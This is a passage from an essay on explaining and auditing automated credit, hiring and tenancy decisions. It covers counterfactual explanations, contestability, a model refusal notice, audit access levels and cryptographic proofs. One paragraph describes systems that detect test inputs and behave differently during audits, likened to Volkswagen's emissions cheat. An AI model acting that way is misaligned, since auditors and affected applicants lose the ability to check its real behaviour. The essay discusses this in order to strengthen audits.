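Wachter and colleagues regard the ideal counterfactual as the one that changes the least, but which one that is depends on the units. The change in debt is smaller in pounds, while the change in income is smaller in percentage terms (28% against 60%). They leave the choice of measure open and suggest that giving several different counterfactuals, taking account of what the person can change, will often be more helpful. This also leaves the lender less freedom to pick a convenient one.

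With a more complicated rule, even a correct counterfactual can be bad advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. She assumes that being two years older makes no difference and that saving even more could not hurt. Some common machine-learning models violate both assumptions, and the explanation includes no warning of this.

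Günther and colleagues therefore want providers to attach a card that states the conditions under which the advice holds. On their sample card, for a model trained on old German loan data, the advice to an applicant is to save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice still holds if she saves more, and whatever her housing, as long as she doesn't open a current account. Changing jobs or having a different number of dependants might alter the result. Such a card can also expose a strange rule, since few people would expect that opening a current account could lead a lender to refuse them.

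### When the applicant thinks the decision is wrong

Advice on how to qualify next time assumes that the refusal was right. An applicant may instead believe that she would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals and similar explanations give her weak grounds for saying so. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong about somebody with a file like hers, but it may still be right about her.

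Three kinds of better evidence should persuade a lender by its own standards. One is an error in the applicant's data that changes the result. Another is disagreement between equally accurate models. If the lender could have chosen any of ten models with the same accuracy, and five of them would have accepted her, the refusal depended on which one it happened to pick. The third is evidence that the system did not use and that outweighs its prediction. Mary Louis believed her 16 years of punctual rent payments were evidence of this kind.

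A loan applicant can find errors in her data by herself, but only the lender can tell her what its other models would have decided. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that information about a model's uncertainty can also help someone challenge a decision, even though it doesn't explain the decision. Evidence that the system ignored is harder to judge, because applicants will send only what helps them. A landlord who reads an applicant's references would want to know how often tenants with similar references pay their rent, but may have no records of that.

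### Do such explanations help people?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for finding counterfactuals but have seldom tested them on people. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports the best test of whether they help someone reapply. Participants played career advisers to students who had failed to get an internship. They chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, aiming for acceptance in as few semesters as possible. The refusal letter contained either a counterfactual or reason codes, which list the factors that counted most. The software that produced the letters had no data on when the college offered each course.

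Both kinds of letter led to acceptance about equally often. But when the timetable clashed with the recommended courses, participants with a counterfactual got their students accepted later, apparently because most of them concentrated on meeting its terms. Participants given two counterfactuals succeeded more often than those given reason codes, but were still slower when the timetable clashed. Adding the relative importance of each reason did not significantly improve results.

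Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, even though they did well with them. Stated preferences are therefore a poor guide to what helps people, which weakens the evidence from surveys. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), for example, counterfactuals were among the most popular explanations for a loan decision, and in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), people found explicit steps more useful than counterfactuals.

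Explanations may work better when they give ranges instead of single values. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024) tested 252 people without special training, who understood an automated decision system better when the explanation gave a range of acceptable values instead of a single value. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a model. Those who saw ranges did better than those with no explanation, while single values made no significant difference. But the difference between ranges and single values was not significant either, so this experiment does not establish that ranges are better. None of the explanations helped people predict the model's output for a new house.

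In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), counterfactual explanations helped people act but may have left them worse at predicting the system's decisions than people who had no explanation. The researchers suspected that people focused on the few factors mentioned and stopped thinking about the rest. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object to the aim of giving people actionable explanations and argue that explanations should promote understanding.

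A notice can serve these aims together by listing the main reasons for the decision and then giving at least two changes that would have been enough to alter it, stated as ranges. The experiments support that combination only indirectly, since none of the participants had really lost a loan or an internship.

### A notice for one refused applicant

The lender in the example could send the following notice.

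| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Decision | On 3 March we refused your application for a loan. Software made this decision and no member of staff reviewed it. |
| Data used | Two years in your current job, from your application. Card debt of £5,000, from your credit bureau's record of 1 February. |
| Inference | An income of £32,000 a year, which we estimated from payments into your bank account. |
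| Main factors | Income added 32 points and time in your job added 4. Card debt took off 15. |
| Score and threshold | You scored 21. We lend to people who score 30 or more. |
| What would have changed the result | Card debt of £2,000 or less, or an income of £41,000 or more in the same job. We will keep this rule until at least 3 September. |
| How reliable the score is | As a test, we lent to 200 people who scored between 20 and 29, and 150 of them repaid. |
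| Appeal | Write to us by 3 April if any of this is wrong or if we have missed something. A loan officer who can reverse the decision will reply with reasons within 14 days. |

The date of the bureau's record would help her spot the missing repayment. She could also check the income estimate against her payslips, which she couldn't do if the notice listed "income" as a factor but left out the figure. The promise to keep the rule for six months matters because she might spend that time paying off her cards.

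A lender would probably be most reluctant to print the line about reliability, because it shows that three in four people with scores like the applicant's repay. The lender may still have good reason to refuse them if one default costs it more than it earns from three good loans. But the applicant would know that the refusal reflected the lender's costs at least as much as any judgement that she was unlikely to repay.

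This notice also reveals the whole rule, because anyone who reads that £32,000 of income added 32 points and £5,000 of debt took off 15 can work out the weights. Removing the points would hide little, since the two counterfactuals still show that £3,000 of debt counts as much as £9,000 of income. A lender with a simple rule therefore has to choose between useful notices and secrecy. When a rule has hundreds of inputs that affect one another, a notice reveals much less, because it describes the rule only for people with similar files.

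### What the operator should ask for

Metropolitan Management apparently didn't know SafeRent's weights, but knowing them might not have helped it much. To choose a threshold sensibly, a landlord needs to know what happens at each one.

Suppose SafeRent could show that a threshold of 443 turns away 40 of every 100 applicants, including 28 who would have paid their rent, while a threshold of 400 turns away 25, including 15 who would have paid. A landlord who lowered the threshold from 443 to 400 would gain 13 tenants who pay and two who don't, and could decide whether that was worthwhile. SafeRent could produce these figures by asking some landlords to accept a few low-scoring applicants at random.

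The figures also have to describe the landlord's own applicants. If few of the tenants in the developer's data had vouchers, the software's overall error rates are a poor guide to its accuracy in a building where half the applicants have them. The landlord should also receive new figures before the developer changes the software, because a threshold that suited one version may be far too high for the next. Talenteria changes its software about once a month.

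### Looking where the interests conflict

Auditors can get much more information than applicants can, but they can't absorb all of it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses this problem with a principal–agent model, in which the principal is a regulator and the agent is, for example, a lender that builds a complex rule for predicting who will repay. The regulator can allow only formulas simple enough to check completely, or it can allow a complex rule but set requirements for a simple summary of it, such as the average effect of a few factors.

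In a made-up example similar to one of theirs, an employer's software deducts 40 points from applicants without a degree and 20 from those with a gap in their CV. Half the applicants lack a degree and half have a gap, and the two are unrelated. The regulator accepts the degree deduction but thinks the gap deduction, which particularly hurts women who have taken time off to raise children, is too large. The regulator can control the average score and the effect of one factor.

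Degrees account for 80% of the variation in scores, so a summary designed to capture as much of the rule as possible would include the effect of degrees but leave out the effect of gaps, which is the only thing in dispute. The table shows how far each applicant's score would be from the one the regulator considers right.

| Deduction for a gap that the regulator considers right | Ban the use of gaps | Allow gaps, check degrees | Allow gaps, check gaps |
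|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 points off | 8 points off | 0 |
| 16 points | 8 points off | 2 points off | 0 |

In the first row, a ban makes everybody lose 2 points when they should lose either 0 or 4, so every score is off by 2 points. If the regulator checks only degrees and the average, the employer keeps its 20-point difference, so people with gaps score 8 points too low and the others 8 points too high. The ban is better in this row because its errors are smaller. In the second row, the two sides nearly agree, and a ban discards useful information to settle a small dispute.

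Blattner and colleagues prove the general version. For the regulator, allowing a complex rule and checking a summary is better than a ban if

disagreement that the summary misses < part of the regulator's ideal rule that a simple rule misses,

with both sides measured as average squared differences in scores. The best summary therefore describes the difference between what the two sides want, even if it describes the rule itself badly. If the regulator suspects discrimination, it should check the factors that best predict which group a person belongs to.

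A ban on complex rules can also create a conflict where there was none. Suppose a hospital and the developer of a diagnostic tool agree about how likely each patient is to be ill, but the developer cares most about younger patients and the hospital mostly treats older ones. A complex rule can be accurate for both groups. If only simple rules are allowed, the developer has to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for the other, and will favor younger patients.

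### Five factors out of 518

Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They built a complex rule from 518 variables and simulated a regulator that could check the effect of only five. Each rule approved everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. The researchers used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to an ethnic or racial minority, and compared approval rates. This table uses the 2023 version of the paper. The prediction error is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of repayment and the actual outcome.

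| Rule | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unchecked | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Complex, regulator checks the five factors that best predict repayment | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Complex, regulator checks the five factors that best predict group membership | About 0 | 0.103 |

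With either check, a complex rule produced a smaller gap and better predictions than a simple rule. But the check on average behaviour already removed four-fifths of the gap, so in these data the choice of factors mattered less than having a check at all. That choice mattered even less in a second test, in which the regulator was worried about defaults in a recession. Prediction error in the simulated recession was about 0.156 with either check and 0.175 with the regulator's preferred simple rule.

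Equal approval rates also don't show that the right people got credit, and the repayment data covered only people whom some lender had accepted. The simulated lender sought only accurate predictions, whereas a lender that wanted to exclude a minority might find combinations of the other 513 variables that the check wouldn't detect. The regulator also had to know what to look for, since an audit for racial differences could easily overlook a lender that charges desperate people more.

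### What can an auditor examine?

Privacy International tested recruitment software with what computer scientists call black-box access, meaning that it submitted CVs and read the scores. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds a third kind, outside-the-box access, which covers the code, training data, documentation, details of how the operator uses the system, and internal test results.

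"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a system. Nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor who can only run queries finds mainly the failures she thought to test for. If she can also see the internal calculations, she can work out which small change to an input would move the result most, and use that to search for failures. Documents can reveal things that are hard to infer from queries, such as whether a hiring model learned from employees' performance or from past recruiters' choices.

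While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is partly true of language models, whose behaviour depends much more on their weights than on the code that runs them. That is a reason to give auditors the weights and data as well as the code, and it doesn't show that testing inputs and outputs is enough.

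*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least query access. With it, an auditor can see how the system behaves, repeat tests easily, and keep using the same method when the developer replaces one kind of model with another. Query access was enough for the comparison of near-identical loan applications that exposed unmentioned biases in language models. However, these advantages depend on the auditor querying the same system that decides about real people.

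An operator can prevent an audit from showing how its deployed system behaves by giving the auditor a different version or adding a filter that changes the model's answers to certain inputs. An operator that knows the test cases can also adjust the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault. The system itself can detect a test if the test files look unlike real ones, as did the models that produced misleading LIME and SHAP explanations. In 2015, American regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that similarly reduced emissions only during official tests.

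An auditor can use a log of real decisions to check whether the version she received is the one the operator uses. She picks past cases at random, runs them through her version and compares the results. If the operator's real system would have decided 1% of cases differently, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the log is genuine and the same input always produces the same result, which isn't true of many language models. Notices to applicants make the log harder to falsify, because an operator that has told an applicant she scored 21 risks being caught if it records a different score.

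Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site in a secure room. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and nuclear inspectors work inside the facilities they inspect. A developer that refuses all of these arrangements can't easily cite the risk of leaks as its reason.

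### Proving that the stated rule was applied

CK, the Austrian phone customer, could not check that the explanation she received described the procedure the agency had used. Cryptography can make such a check possible without publishing the rule. A lender, for example, first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the weights in its scoring rule. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but the lender can't later produce different weights that match it. With each decision, the lender supplies a *zero-knowledge proof* that the committed rule produced the score from that person's data.

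In outline, software turns the calculation into a list of equations. For the refused borrower, one equation sets the hidden weight for income times 32 equal to the first part of her score, and another sets the sum of the parts equal to 21. The lender then encodes all the hidden values so that a single false one would spoil a large part of the code. The checker examines a few randomly chosen places in the code, which reveal nothing useful about the weights. A lender that had used different weights would almost certainly fail the check.

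The lender could also prove a counterfactual this way, by running the committed rule on her data with the debt reduced to £2,000. Auditors could ask for proof that everybody's decision came from the same rule.

Proofs for ordinary scoring models already take only modest computing time. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that proofs for models that use tables of data took less than a second to produce and between 135 and 327 milliseconds to check. At one second per proof, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would need about 28 hours of computing. Producing a proof takes thousands of times longer than making the decision without one, but the decision itself takes only microseconds.

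For language models with tens of billions of weights, however, proofs are still prohibitively expensive, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered such proofs as a product. It estimates that the delay and computing costs for the most advanced models are orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

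Special hardware is a faster alternative to cryptographic proofs. A protected part of a chip runs the program and signs a record of what it ran. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which designs proofs for fair-lending statistics, acknowledges that such hardware runs at nearly normal speed, while its own proofs take seconds for each batch of data. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

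With either method, the lender can prove that it followed its rule, but not that the rule is good. If the credit bureau has recorded the wrong debt, a valid proof will show only that the rule gives a score of 21 for that incorrect data.

### Different disclosures for different readers

Cofone and Strandburg, who proposed judging secrecy by a system's error profile, argue that disclosure can be partial, come in stages, go through an intermediary or differ by audience. Even where gaming or copying is a danger, they think operators can ordinarily reveal the main features of the training data and the system's design without increasing that danger.

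For the lender, this might mean publishing the outcome it predicts and its error rates for each group, and sending the notice only to the applicant. If the error rates were much higher for one group, an inspector could demand the weights and the log. Each stage would give the next reader a reason to look, so the lender would not have to reveal everything at the start. The first stage is the weak point, because an operator that reports flattering error rates may never reach the second. Someone would have to check a random sample of operators whose figures look fine.

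Dowding and Taylor are less confident in what individuals can do with information. A company can open a program's code and data to a trusted auditor, which is impossible with a human agent's mind. If the program is simple enough to follow, the company can then make a believable promise about how the program will behave. In general, though, they think trust has to depend on institutions that produce and spread reliable judgements about systems. To protect applicants as well as users, such an institution would also need the power to order changes.

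Both proposals face an objection from *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, a 2011 article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argued that people mostly don't read the disclosures the law requires, don't understand those they read, and can't use them to make better decisions. Shortening one notice helps little, because people receive so many others. The Verivox survey, in which more than half of Germans had never looked up their credit score, fits this view.

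The objection is strongest against notices that arrive before anything has gone wrong, such as New York's warning that an algorithm set a price using personal data. It is weaker against refusal notices, because someone who has just been denied a loan wants to know why. Some mistakes also come to light even if few people read carefully. Suppose a software fault doubles the card debt recorded for 10% of refused applicants. If only 30 of 1,000 refused applicants check their figures, about three should find the fault, and one good complaint could lead the lender to correct everyone's record. A mistake in only one person's record will go uncorrected unless she checks it herself.

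Disclosures to auditors largely avoid the objection that people don't read notices, because auditors have to read what they receive. But auditors can still do the job badly, as New York City's agency apparently did when it checked employers' use of hiring software. Relying on institutions therefore depends on officials looking closely, though it is easier to test a few officials with planted errors than to teach millions of applicants to read notices.

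Some protections don't require anyone to read anything. For example, a rule could require the lender to fetch fresh data from the bureau before refusing any applicant within ten points of the threshold. The applicant with 21 points would then have got her loan without learning that her record was wrong.
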